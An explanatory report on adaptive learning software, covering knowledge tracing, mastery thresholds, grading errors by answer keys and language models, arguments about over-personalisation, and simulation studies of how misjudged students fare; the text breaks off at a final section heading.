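# Adaptive instruction from learner-behaviour data: over-personalisation, misjudged students and human oversight

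## How adaptive instruction turns behaviour into a learning path

Adaptive instruction is teaching in which software chooses or changes material for each student based on data about that student's behaviour. After answering a question on fractions, a pupil may get a harder question, a hint, or the same lesson again, depending on her answer and how she worked on it. Adaptive instruction includes tutoring programs that follow a student through each step of a problem, recommenders that pick the next exercise, and chatbots that teach in conversation. Researchers sometimes use "personalised learning", "adaptive learning" and "intelligent tutoring" as synonyms and sometimes distinguish between them, as Kucharski, Braun and colleagues noted in *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (2025).

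Most adaptive instruction systems have two parts. The learner model is a running estimate of what a student knows, can do or is feeling. The content policy uses this estimate to choose the next task, hint or lesson, and the resulting sequence is the student's learning path. The estimate can be wrong, or the policy can tailor the path so tightly that the student misses things worth learning.

### From mastery learning to tutoring chatbots

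The central idea predates the software. In 1968 the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom proposed mastery learning, in which a student must reach a high standard on one unit (90% on a test, say) before starting the next. Students who fall short get more teaching and another test. Bloom wanted students to take as long as they needed to reach the same standard, whereas an ordinary class gives everyone the same time and lets achievement vary. The psychologist Fred Keller developed a self-paced version for college courses in the same decade. Setting and marking the tests took a lot of work under both schemes.

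Computers could test students continuously. In 1983 a group at Carnegie Mellon University began building two tutors, one for the programming language LISP and one for geometry proofs. Each program contained rules that could solve the exercises in the way students should, and it compared every step a student took with the steps those rules would produce (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995, *Cognitive Tutors*). The LISP tutor also estimated the probability that the student had learned each rule, and assigned more practice until the probabilities were high enough. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) describes this method, a variation on one that Richard Atkinson published in 1972.

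The tutors came into use more slowly in schools than in the laboratory. Public school teachers had been unwilling to let students move ahead at their own rate, which was the purpose of the tracing. Anderson and colleagues reported in 1995 that Pittsburgh's teachers had only recently agreed to it. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) reported in *Modeling Student Knowledge* that by the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 schools in 14 states were teaching with the group's algebra and geometry tutors.

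Knowledge tracing in this form dominated for two decades, until neural networks entered the field in 2015, and it is still widely used. Language models then removed the most expensive part of building a tutor, which was having experts write every rule by hand. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a single prompt now produces a fluent conversational tutor, and that products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo reach millions of students. The newer tutors cover far more subjects, but *DeepTutor* (2026) notes that they often put less emphasis on an explicit learner model that a person could inspect.

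### One answer through the loop

Take an invented student, Dilan, who is thirteen and practising linear equations. The screen shows 4x = 2. He types ".5" and presses enter.

The software grades Dilan's response, in the simplest case by comparing it with a stored answer. It then logs the student, the problem, the skill the problem exercises, whether the response was right, the seconds taken and any hints opened. The learner model uses the grade to update its estimate of whether Dilan has that skill. The content policy uses the new estimate to select a task, perhaps another one-step equation or a two-step one. Dilan's answer to that task becomes the next entry in the log.

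In this design the learner model receives only the grade, not the answer. If the stored answer is "1/2" and the program does not treat ".5" as equivalent, the log records an error, and every later step relies on that record. A correct answer recorded as wrong is a false negative, and the field has had this problem since it began. Some versions of the LISP tutor let students finish a whole program before checking it, so students could write working code that the tutor's rules could not generate. The Carnegie Mellon group had the tutor run unrecognised code on a set of test cases, and about 5% of those solutions worked.

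Systems also differ in how much say the student has over the next task. Kucharski and colleagues distinguish software that enforces the next step, software that suggests it, and software that offers a restricted set of options. If the system's estimate of a student is wrong, the student must still follow an enforced step but can ignore a suggested one if they realise that they should.

### What the log records

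Correctness is the signal that tutors have used longest, but the log usually holds more.

| Signal | What the software records | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Right or wrong, often on the first attempt only | Knowledge |
| Hints | How many hints the student opened, and how detailed | Mostly knowledge; heavy use can also mean the student is hunting for the answer |
| Response time | Seconds from question to answer | Both: a quick right answer suggests fluency, a quick wrong one suggests a guess |
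| Clicks | Pages opened, videos started, menus visited | Engagement |
| Persistence | Retries after an error, problems finished, return visits | Mostly engagement; long effort without success points to a missing skill |

Classic knowledge tracing discards most of this behavioural data. It counts only the first attempt at each item and usually treats a request for help as a wrong answer, as the course notes *KT Learning Lab 1* explain. A cautious student who opens a hint to confirm what she already thinks is therefore recorded the same way as one who has no idea how to begin.

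The lower rows of the table are harder to interpret. Adak and colleagues stress that an estimate of mastery contains no information about confusion, frustration or engagement. A system that responds to these states therefore needs to estimate them separately. A teacher can check a skill with a test, but there is no equally direct check for attention or motivation, and whether the recorded behaviour predicts learning at all is an empirical question. The behaviour can also have causes that the designer did not plan for. Corbett and colleagues cite a field study by Janet Schofield in a Pittsburgh classroom, where students arrived early, worked past the bell and competed to be first to fill the on-screen bars that displayed their estimated skills. A log would show great persistence, which came partly from interest in algebra and evidently also from a wish to win.

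### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing means estimating a student's knowledge of each skill from the sequence of right and wrong answers. The Bayesian version assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it, and it tracks the probability P that the student has it. Four numbers govern the calculation:

- the prior, the probability that the student already has the skill before practice starts;
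- the slip probability S, the chance of a wrong answer from a student who has the skill;
- the guess probability G, the chance of a right answer from a student who lacks it;
- the learning probability T, the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up at each opportunity to practise.

*StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the update in two steps. The first applies Bayes' rule to the grade to get a revised probability, K, that the student had the skill when answering.

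After a correct answer: K = P(1 − S) / (P(1 − S) + (1 − P)G)

After an incorrect answer: K = PS / (PS + (1 − P)(1 − G))

The second step allows for the possibility that the student has just learned something from the practice:

New P = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose Dilan starts with P = 0.40, and the skill has a slip probability of 0.10, a guess probability of 0.20 and a learning probability of 0.15. The chance that he has the skill and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The chance that he lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. A correct answer therefore gives K = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The learning step then adds 0.25 × 0.15, raising the estimate to about 0.79.

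If the software marks the same ".5" as wrong, the chance that Dilan has the skill and slipped is 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, and the chance that he lacks it and failed is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. K is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08. The learning step raises the estimate to about 0.22, compared with 0.79 when the software marks the same answer as correct.

The size of that gap depends on the four parameters. Corbett and colleagues fitted them in advance to the records of earlier students, then adjusted them for each new student based on their errors on a few required problems. A lower slip probability makes each recorded error count more. If S had been 0.05, K after the misgraded answer would have been 0.04 instead of 0.08.

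The equations contain no term for grading mistakes. If some of the earlier students' answers were misgraded, the fitted slip probability will include the average rate of misgrading, but this helps little when a student is misgraded much more often than average. Dilan always types decimals, so the software may misgrade him on every problem whose solution is a fraction, while the model treats each grade as independent evidence.

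### The mastery threshold

The system moves a student on when the estimated probability that they have mastered each skill reaches a cut-off called the mastery threshold. In the Carnegie Mellon tutors, this was 0.95 for every skill in a section. Until the student reached it, the tutor kept assigning problems chosen for their weak skills.

If the software grades Dilan's answer correctly, his estimate is 0.79, and one more right answer raises it to just over 0.95. If it misgrades the answer, his estimate is 0.22, and he needs three right answers in a row, which raise it to 0.62, 0.90 and then 0.98. The error therefore gives him two extra problems, provided the software grades the rest correctly. This is mild over-practice, meaning drill on a skill the student already has. The opposite fault is under-practice, in which the system moves a student on from a skill he lacks. Lucky guesses can easily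 cause it, because a classmate who guessed correctly twice would pass 0.95 just as Dilan does after two right answers.

Designers set different thresholds. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system that simulates learners, counts a skill as mastered from 0.7, which Dilan would pass with a single correct answer. A high threshold makes under-practice less likely but over-practice more likely, and the equations do not determine which a school should prefer.

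Students also move on before reaching the threshold when time is short. The high school tutors capped the number of problems in each section because students had only about 25 to 45 hours a year at the computer. Students who reached the cap moved on even if some skills were still below 0.95. At the group's research site in Pittsburgh, an average of 18% of students mastered every skill in a section, so for most students the cap determined when they moved on, and the learner model mainly determined which problems they worked on before then.

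A probability of 0.95 is also an estimate of performance inside the tutor. In one university study, with 25 students working to the threshold, the model overestimated later test scores by about 8% on average. The same group later traced this to students who had picked up habits that worked only in the tutor's interface, such as choosing whichever operator the skill display had not yet ticked off. The overestimate was larger for students with weaker factual knowledge.

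### The Rasch formula

Knowledge tracing in its classic form ignores the fact that some problems on the same skill are harder than others. Test designers have long handled difficulty with the Rasch formula, which places students and tasks on one scale:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of success depends only on the difference between the student's ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% for a student one unit above the task and falls to 27% for a student one unit below it. A content policy can set a target success rate that is demanding but not discouraging, then use the formula to find a task whose difficulty produces that rate.

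This makes the effect of a wrong estimate easy to compute. Suppose the policy aims for 73% correct answers and the system rates a student's ability one unit too low. It will select tasks two units below her true ability, and she will get 88% of them right. The tasks won't challenge her enough, but nothing on the screen will show that anything is wrong. Her successes are also evidence that the estimate is too low, so a system that updates quickly may recover. Depending on the system's design, later data can either correct such errors or compound them.

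### What neural networks and language models change

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced the Bayesian method's four parameters with a recurrent neural network, which updates a long list of numbers after each answer, using a rule learned from the data. From the exercises a student has done and whether each answer was right, the network predicts the student's chance of success on every exercise in the collection. No expert has to label the skills, and the content policy can use the network to compare possible next exercises and pick the one with the best predicted result. On records from 47,495 Khan Academy students, the network scored 0.85 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 for the Bayesian method.

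Researchers have disputed the size of that lead. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) argued in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* that simpler models can perform just as well, and Pradhan and colleagues cite later comparisons in which the gap narrows once the Bayesian method allows for forgetting. There is less dispute that the network is harder to interpret. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) observes that it predicts right and wrong answers without estimating any skill that a person could name. Dilan's teacher would find it much harder to object to a list of 200 unlabelled numbers than to a bar labelled "one-step equations".

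Language-model tutors change the evidence available about a student, because the student explains, asks and half-answers in ordinary prose. The system has to infer from that prose which skill is involved and whether the student has it, but often it doesn't. A language model used alone responds to the current exchange and keeps no lasting record of what the student has mastered, according to *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026). Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of language-model tutors and found an explicit learner model in 20, of which 14 used it to shape what the tutor did next. Only nine studies combined a learner model, adaptation to it, a stated teaching policy and some measured outcome.

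A general language model given a student's whole history may not be a good substitute for a specialised tracing model. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, tested both kinds on predicting students' next answers on an online learning platform. The tracing models were right 72 to 73% of the time. The general models, used without extra training, reached at most 66.5%, the same accuracy as predicting from each question's average success rate with no information about the student. These general models were small and are now dated, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. Even the best tracing model got more than a quarter of its predictions wrong, partly because students make slips and guess, which are hard to predict from past answers.

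When a student answers with a sentence or a photographed page of working, a model grades it, so the model, rather than an answer key, may mark a correct answer wrong. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies that used language models to score children's short written answers. The models agreed with human markers less than human markers agree with each other, and some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were the hardest for the models. Young children's spelling is part of the problem, because an adult can usually sound out a phonetic guess that rarely appears in a model's training text. Most of those results come from models that are several generations old.

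Newer systems do better, though unevenly. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), most disagreements with human graders began with a misread page. On one question, the marking scheme accepted either a vector or its negative, but GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected the negative, the same kind of error as with Dilan's decimal, now at university level. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) reports a false-negative rate of 0.58% on handwritten answers, and three of 61 exams would have received a lower grade than they deserved. Students in that scheme get their papers back and can complain, whereas a tutor that misgrades an answer uses the grade to pick the next problem before anyone can object.

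### Two different failures

Over-personalisation means tailoring instruction so closely to a student's past behaviour that the student misses helpful material, challenge or choice. Misjudgement means that the learner model's estimate of a student's knowledge or state is wrong by enough to change the learning path. The two are easy to confuse because both can leave a student doing the same narrow set of exercises.

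Adaptive software can over-personalise instruction even when its model of a student is accurate. Suppose the software grades Dilan perfectly, and its log correctly shows over six weeks that he finishes bare equations quickly and abandons about half of his word problems. The content policy is designed to keep him working, so it sends him more bare equations, and his completion rate goes up. By spring he has attempted four word problems and lost the practice he most needed.

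Now suppose the answer key rejects his answers because they are decimals. The system's estimate for a skill he has drops to 0.22, and he spends an afternoon on one-step equations he could already do. The rest of his course stays as varied as anyone's. This is misjudgement, and so far it has wasted some of his time and perhaps irritated him.

A false estimate and a narrow path can each cause the other. If word problems unlock only when the estimate for equations reaches 0.95, Dilan's decimal habit may hold his estimate below that threshold and keep him from word problems for weeks. Conversely, a policy that assigns him only bare equations collects evidence only about bare equations. If the learner model treats both kinds of problem as a single skill called "linear equations", his estimate will easily pass the threshold, and the software will move him to a unit that requires him to turn a paragraph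 into an equation, which he has hardly ever done.

The two cases need different repairs. Accepting ".5" as an answer fixes the second Dilan's problem but does nothing for the first, whose data were accurate. He needs a different rule for choosing his tasks. In both cases the teacher's screen shows forty equations in a row, and she cannot tell from the path alone which problem Dilan has.

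## Arguments for and against close tailoring

Suppose Dilan has done forty bare equations but only four word problems by spring. Several critics argue that close tailoring tends to produce paths like his even when the learner model is accurate. They disagree about what he loses, and their evidence ranges from decades of memory experiments to a comparison with social media.

### Four kinds of narrowing

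A student's learning path can narrow in content, difficulty, teaching method or choice, and it can narrow in one of these without narrowing in the others. A student might cover the whole syllabus but get only easy tasks, or get hard and varied tasks but never choose one. Each kind of narrowing therefore needs to be measured separately.

| What narrows | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
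| Content | Dilan stops getting word problems | How evenly his tasks spread across topics and task types, tracked over months |
| Difficulty | Nearly every task is one he can already do | His success rate in practice, together with a test some weeks later |
| Teaching method | Every error brings the same kind of hint | The share of tasks in each format (worked example, graph, discussion), and whether the format changes after an error |
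| Choice | The software picks every task | How many different options he gets, how often he departs from the recommendation, and how well he plans his study without the software |

A narrow path can be appropriate, since forty equations may be just what a student needs a week before an exam on equations. To show that a narrow path does harm, researchers have to measure learning as well as the path, and most don't. Rüdian (2026), in *Personalization in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, reviewed a decade of papers from the field's two main conferences and found 234 that described a working form of personalisation. Only 60 of them measured its effect on what students learned.

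### Familiar material and new material

Verghis, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond personalization*, put the argument about content in its most general form:

- The software infers what a student likes and can do from past behaviour alone.
- It selects material that the student will probably find familiar and manageable, and the results feed the next selection.
- The student therefore keeps repeating past strengths and never finds out what else she could do.

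They call this "self-looping" personalisation. Both premises are empirical claims about how products work, but the article is an opinion piece, and they state that they did no fieldwork and evaluated no particular platform. They argue by analogy with social media, where recommendation systems can create echo chambers. Kucirkova makes the same comparison in *The promise and pitfalls of personalised learning with new EdTech*, where she argues that much educational software copies the "like-like" design of social media, in which a user who likes one item gets a similar one, then another closer still. She doesn't count how many products work this way. Singh and Mohamad (2025), in *Decoupling Personalised and Adaptive Learning in AI-Enhanced Education*, repeat a warning that a system which predicts what learners need will end up prescribing it. This is also a prediction, unsupported by measurements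 of the paths learners take.

The analogy depends on the filter bubble, Eli Pariser's term for how personalisation algorithms narrow what people see. Researchers disagree about how well the idea describes even the media. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) holds that the evidence supports it, citing a study in which recommendations based on similar users' choices became less varied over time. Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, note that people generally find a broader range of news through search and social media than by going directly to news sites, and that gradual narrowing has not been tested enough.

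Even a firm result about news feeds would not transfer directly to tutoring. A feed is typically designed to keep people watching, while the Carnegie Mellon tutors identified the skills a student was weakest in, which is nearly the opposite of like-like design. The argument applies best to software that selects by similarity, predicted success or engagement, as Dilan's does. In *AI and Personalized Learning* (2024, revised 2025), Laak and Aru make a contrary complaint, that individual paths are only different routes through the same fixed body of knowledge. If they are right, all students who finish the course cover the same syllabus and miss only what lies outside it.

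Some direct evidence from education comes from a study of a course recommender at the University of California, Berkeley, which used a neural network to predict from enrolment histories which courses a student would take next. Pardos and Jiang (2019), in *Combating the Filter Bubble*, asked 70 undergraduates to rate suggestions from several methods on a five-point scale, though only 50 rated the network's because of a login fault. For the statement "I did not know about this course before", the network averaged 1.82. A method that matched catalogue descriptions to the student's favourite course, and allowed only one result per department, averaged 3.90. However, students were less interested in taking the courses this method suggested, rating their interest at 2.90, compared with 3.57 for the network's suggestions.

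So prediction from past behaviour favoured familiar courses, and a simple rule added variety but made the suggestions somewhat less appealing. The study covered only one set of suggestions per student, so it could not show whether they narrowed over the years. Pardos and Jiang then split the tool in two. The network sorted courses that met a degree requirement, and a separate "Explore" tab offered similar courses from inside and outside the student's department.

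Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, tested the feedback loop in an experiment. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that it began with 343 people and the analysis included 200. Participants learned to sort invented aliens into eight categories by clicking boxes to reveal up to six features. For some participants, an algorithm chose the aliens predicted to get the most clicks. These participants saw a less even mix of categories than the control group, while those who chose for themselves sampled all eight almost evenly. The personalised groups made more errors than the control group when sorting new aliens, and they were often confident when wrong, especially about categories they had rarely or never seen.

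This experiment is the best evidence for the argument, because it shows both a feedback loop that narrows content and worse learning. But the task was artificial, the participants were not using educational software, and the algorithm optimised for clicks. A tutor that optimised for mastery might not have the same effect.

Bahg and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which a school could also calculate from its own logs. The school would multiply each category's share of the tasks by the natural logarithm of one over that share, then add up the results. Eight equally common categories give 2.08, the maximum for eight, and a single category gives zero. Dilan's forty equations and four word problems give 0.30, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two types.

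The result depends on how tasks are categorised. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites research in which variety across broad categories hid narrowing within them. If Dilan's log has only the labels "algebra", "geometry" and "statistics", his path could look balanced even though every task is a bare calculation. The same paper separates narrowing that begins with the user's interests from narrowing that the system imposes. Dilan's case involves both, since he abandoned word problems before the software stopped offering them. Comparing the tasks it offered with the tasks he finished would show how much each kind contributed.

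### Easy practice and lasting learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well a student does during practice, from learning, which is what the student can still do weeks later or on a new kind of problem. Laak and Aru argue that adaptive systems mostly optimise for performance. Conditions that improve performance can leave learning unchanged or weaken it, so a learning path that maximises correct answers during practice may reduce what the student can do a month later.

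The claim about memory has strong experimental support. Researchers use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve retention. *A Special Issue Introduction* lists three: testing oneself instead of rereading, spacing study sessions instead of massing them, and mixing different kinds of item (interleaving) instead of finishing one kind at a time. All three seem to work by making the learner think harder about the material. For example, a student who returns to an item after a gap notices that the memory has faded and pays closer attention than if the item were repeated immediately.

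Students often don't notice the benefit of effortful learning. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) cites a study in which students in active classes learned more but believed they had learned less, and argues that tutors that supply quick, fluent answers remove effort that learning needs. Charles (2025) argues similarly for "productive struggle" in an opinion piece, *AI over-personalisation can hinder learning*. If they are right, high completion rates and satisfied students are poor evidence that a learning path is working.

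It is less clear that adaptive systems remove these difficulties. The experiments compared ways of arranging practice, not the success rates a tutor should aim for. A tutor could aim for 85% right answers and still space its questions and mix the topics. Laak and Aru themselves say that adaptive systems usually spread practice out. The criticism applies more to classic knowledge tracing, where three right answers in a row raise the estimate of Dilan's skill by the same amount whether he gives them within five minutes or over three weeks. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) suggests that thresholds above 0.95 might better account for forgetting. The research on spacing instead suggests checking the skill again later.

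Difficulty can also do harm. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* argues that the benefits of testing students and having them generate answers themselves depend on how many connected pieces of information they must hold in mind at once. A beginner facing a complicated problem may have no capacity left to learn from the added difficulty. *Contemporary pedagogy?* concludes that teachers who want to use difficulty well must constantly monitor what each learner can manage. Learner models are built to do this monitoring, so the research on difficulty gives designers a reason to change what they tailor for, but no obvious reason to stop tailoring.

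The time that practice takes also matters. *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance* defines the efficiency of a practice attempt as the gain in later recall divided by the time the attempt takes. Suppose a hard problem raises the chance of later recall by 10 percentage points in two minutes, and an easy one raises it by 4 points in thirty seconds. The hard problem produces a larger gain per attempt, but the easy one is more efficient, at 8 points a minute compared with 5.

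Designers can also build challenge into the content policy. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes a policy that earns nothing when the student fails and earns more for success on harder tasks:

Expected reward = (task difficulty − lowest difficulty available) × chance of success

Very easy tasks earn little reward because their difficulty is low, and very hard ones earn little because the student usually fails. With the Rasch formula and tasks at every level, the best task for a student whose ability is three units above the easiest task is one the student has a 61% chance of getting right. The chance is 75% for a student five units above and 36% for a student one unit above, so the weakest students would fail almost two tasks in three, which could drive them away. *Optimizing Mastery Learning* cites studies from the 1970s in which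 students took part less once their expected accuracy fell below 80%, and newer work suggesting that novelty and variation can offset some of the discouragement. The reward formula also does not measure learning directly, so a designer would still need the delayed test.

A system can respond to an error by showing the same idea in another form, such as a graph beside the equation, and *AI powered adaptive learning in mathematics education* argues that this suits mathematics better than only lowering the difficulty. When Dilan gives up on a word problem, the software could draw a diagram of it instead of sending him another equation. A log of right and wrong answers isn't enough to tell whether a system does this, so the log also needs to record which representations the student saw and when he switched between them.

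### Students who never choose

Self-regulated learning means setting goals, choosing how to study, checking one's own understanding and changing approach when something isn't working. Laak and Aru argue that students develop these skills by making such decisions themselves. A recommendation engine that controls the goals, content and order of tasks makes the decisions for them, so they may learn the subject without learning how to study.

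They illustrate this with a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein raised two kittens in darkness except for sessions in a carousel. One kitten could move around by itself while the other rode passively, and only the active kitten developed normal vision. The comparison is weak evidence because the passive kitten had no other chance to link sight with movement, whereas a student who follows a prescribed path in algebra still decides how to revise for history.

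Laak and Aru also cite a 2021 study by Harati and colleagues in which students' self-regulation skills declined while they used a well-known learning platform. Laak and Aru describe no comparison with students who didn't use the platform, so something else may have caused the decline. The study still supports the argument better than the evidence from kittens does.

Verghis and colleagues argue from motivation instead. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people stay motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. External rewards that feel controlling can weaken a person's own interest. On this view, software that decides every step and hands out badges for compliance may keep students busy while their interest in the subject fades. Laak and Aru cite a study in which leaderboards and badges lowered motivation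 and exam scores, but also two meta-analyses that linked game elements to better learning outcomes. These studies concern rewards, which a course with the same lessons for everyone can also use, so they provide little evidence about tailoring.

An obvious objection is that many students choose badly. Laak and Aru concede that learners without self-regulation skills overwhelmingly pick the least effective strategies, and *Learning Through Retrieval Variability* notes that learners often prefer methods that feel easy over ones that help them remember. Given the choice, Dilan would probably do equations. The people who chose their own aliens did sample widely, but they disliked no category of alien as much as Dilan dislikes word problems.

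Both sides can be right, because a student who chooses badly may need the software to choose today and may also need practice in choosing. Some systems give students that practice. In Betty's Brain, middle-school students teach a virtual character by building a map of causes and effects. Laak and Aru cite a 2008 study in which features for setting goals and checking progress led to better performance and more transfer to new topics. *Adaptive Navigational Support and Explainable Recommendations in a Personalized Programming Practice System* (Barria-Pineda, Akhuseyinoglu and Brusilovsky) describes a tool for Java students that recommends exercises and explains why, but leaves the others open. Options that all lead to similar work offer little choice, so a menu of three bare equations would give Dilan almost none. Unlike analogies, trials that compare student choice with system choice can test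 how much freedom helps.

### Shared lessons

The last argument concerns the class as a whole. Students learn partly by explaining ideas to one another and hearing how others approached the same problem. If thirty pupils each follow a different path, they have fewer problems in common to discuss. Laak and Aru base this argument on the theory that people build knowledge together, and say that personalised systems seldom support face-to-face collaboration. Kucirkova adds that grouping children by similar scores or preferences reduces their contact with people who think differently. *The flip side of ALS*, an open textbook chapter for teachers, points out that software can't detect when the mood of a class is right for a new idea.

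None of them measures whether discussion declines when a class starts using adaptive software. A researcher could count how many of the week's tasks any two classmates have both done, then record how often pupils discuss their work. The count alone wouldn't show whether discussion had declined, because pupils can do the same problems without talking about them.

Teaching everyone at one pace, the practice Bloom wanted to replace, also has drawbacks, because it leaves some pupils behind and holds others back. A pupil who can't yet solve 4x = 2 will get little from a class discussion of simultaneous equations.

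Schools can combine tailored and shared lessons. Kucirkova proposes "personalised pluralisation", which combines material chosen for the individual with material for the whole class, including some that differs from what the pupil already knows. Laak and Aru would vary the mix by age, with more shared and teacher-led work for young children, who are least able to regulate their own study. The high schools that used the Carnegie Mellon tutors had a similar mix because computer time was limited, which left the other lessons free for shared work.

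## What models and simulations show about compounding misjudgement

A wrong estimate can also limit what a student gets to study, as when the answer key doesn't accept Dilan's decimals and the software keeps him on one-step equations. Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens in schools because they can't directly observe what a student knows, so many study misjudgement in simulations. They write a program that stands in for the student, with a known skill level and learning rate, then connect it to a knowledge-tracing program and count how often the estimate is wrong. The results depend largely on the rules they give the simulated student, so those rules need as much scrutiny as the results.

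### One threshold for fast and slow learners

In the simplest case, two kinds of student learn one skill. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated students who all started without the skill and had the same slip and guess probabilities, both 0.2. They differed only in their probability of learning the skill from each exercise, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.3 for fast ones. Slow learners therefore needed about 20 exercises on average to learn it, and fast learners needed three or four.

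A company that sells to many schools would probably fit one model to all its students. Doroudi and Brunskill likewise fitted one model to 200 simulated students from both groups. Its learning probability was 0.096, between the values for the two groups. They then used the model, with the usual threshold of 0.95, to decide when 5,000 new learners of each kind could stop practising. For comparison, they tried the correct model for each group and two rules that count right answers in a row.

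| When practice stops | Slow learners who still lack the skill | Fast learners who still lack the skill | Surplus exercises, slow | Surplus exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone reaches 0.95 | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The group's own model reaches 0.95 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

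Under the shared model, slow learners account for almost all the under-practice. Both groups get about five surplus exercises, but these are a larger burden for a fast learner, who needed only a few exercises. A stricter rule nearly removes the gap between the groups but requires about ten surplus exercises from everyone. The shared model is still much fairer than no adaptation. If every student did the same fixed number of exercises, getting the gap as small would take about 46 surplus exercises per student.

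Real students have shown the same pattern. Corbett and Anderson noticed in 1994 that their model underestimated students who made few errors. These students got more exercises than they needed and did better on the test than the model predicted. Students who made many errors got fewer exercises than they needed and did worse than predicted. Adjusting the parameters for each student improved the predictions, but in later experiments the weaker students still scored lower on the test after the model had classified nearly all students as having mastered the material.

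Doroudi and Brunskill's second experiment suggests a reason. They kept Bayesian knowledge tracing as the model but simulated students who improved a little with each exercise, instead of gaining the skill all at once. When the shared model declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group left the gap unchanged, at 45% and 56%. A tracing method that assumed gradual improvement brought both groups to about 96%. But when they applied this method to students who learned all at once, slow learners did 19 more exercises than they needed and fast learners did 10 more. In practice, a designer doesn't know which kind of learning to assume, and real students may learn in both ways.

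### Accurate predictions and unequal teaching

Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, took the same fast and slow learners through 20 skills. Doroudi and Brunskill had counted a tutor as equitable if all students ended up with the same knowledge, however long it took. Tschiatschek and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the tutor to teach every student every skill in the fewest exercises possible. No real tutor could meet it, because the tutor would have to know each student's learning rate before the first exercise, but researchers can use the standard to rank tutors.

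When each group was given the other group's model, fast learners did 184 exercises, compared with 121 under their own. Slow learners under the fast learners' model moved on having learned only 64% of the skills.

The update equations explain the second result. In the fast learners' model, each exercise has a 30% chance of teaching the skill, so the estimate stays near 0.40 even after a run of errors, and two right answers in a row then raise it past 0.95. In the slow learners' model, the estimate falls to about 0.07 after the same errors, and passing 0.95 takes four right answers in a row. A student who lacks the skill has a 4% chance of guessing two answers in a row, but only a 0.16% chance of guessing four. Slow learners also practise for longer before learning the skill, which gives them more chances to guess two in a row.

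Raising the threshold to 0.998 let slow learners taught with the wrong model learn 95% of the skills, but fast learners then did 175 exercises instead of 121. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose a better remedy that starts with both models and, after each answer, gives more weight to the one that fits the student better. Over 20 skills, both groups learned about 97% of the material in almost exactly as many exercises as with the correct models. The method also worked fairly well for students whose learning rate matched neither model. But it assumes that a student who is slow to learn one skill is slow to learn them all, and it needs answers from several skills before it reaches its full benefit.

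Developers usually judge a learner model by how well it predicts the next answer, but a model that predicts equally well for each group can still be unfair. Tschiatschek and colleagues constructed a case in which a model scored 0.672 for one group and 0.673 for the other on the usual measure of predictive accuracy. When this model determined when students stopped practising, the first group learned 28.7% of the skills and the second 74.7%. With the correct models, both groups learned about 96%, although the accuracy scores were further apart, at 0.739 and 0.671.

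The even-handed model had a learning probability of 0.65 and a slip probability of 0.4. With these parameters, a student who gets the second exercise right reaches an estimated mastery probability of 0.97 and moves on. A student who gets the first six exercises wrong also passes 0.95, because the high learning probability raises the estimate after every exercise and the high slip probability weakens the evidence from wrong answers. No sensible developer would choose these parameters by hand, but the accuracy score doesn't reveal the problem, and a developer who compared only the two groups' scores would approve the model.

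When a learner model chooses which questions students answer, the resulting data can hide the model's errors. In *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek simulated 5,000 students who each answered 50 of 200 questions, which software chose to hit a target success rate. One learner model sorted the questions correctly into two skills, and another put 50 of them under the wrong skill. When the faulty model chose the questions, the two models predicted the answers about equally well. The correct model predicted them better only when other models had chosen the questions.

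Nižnan and colleagues contrast this with weather forecasting, where a bad forecast doesn't alter the weather it will be tested against. They also found that adding a little noise to a perfect model barely changed its predictive accuracy but changed many of the questions students received. The simulation didn't include learning, so it couldn't show whether the different questions taught any less well.

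### Skipping the steps a student has mastered

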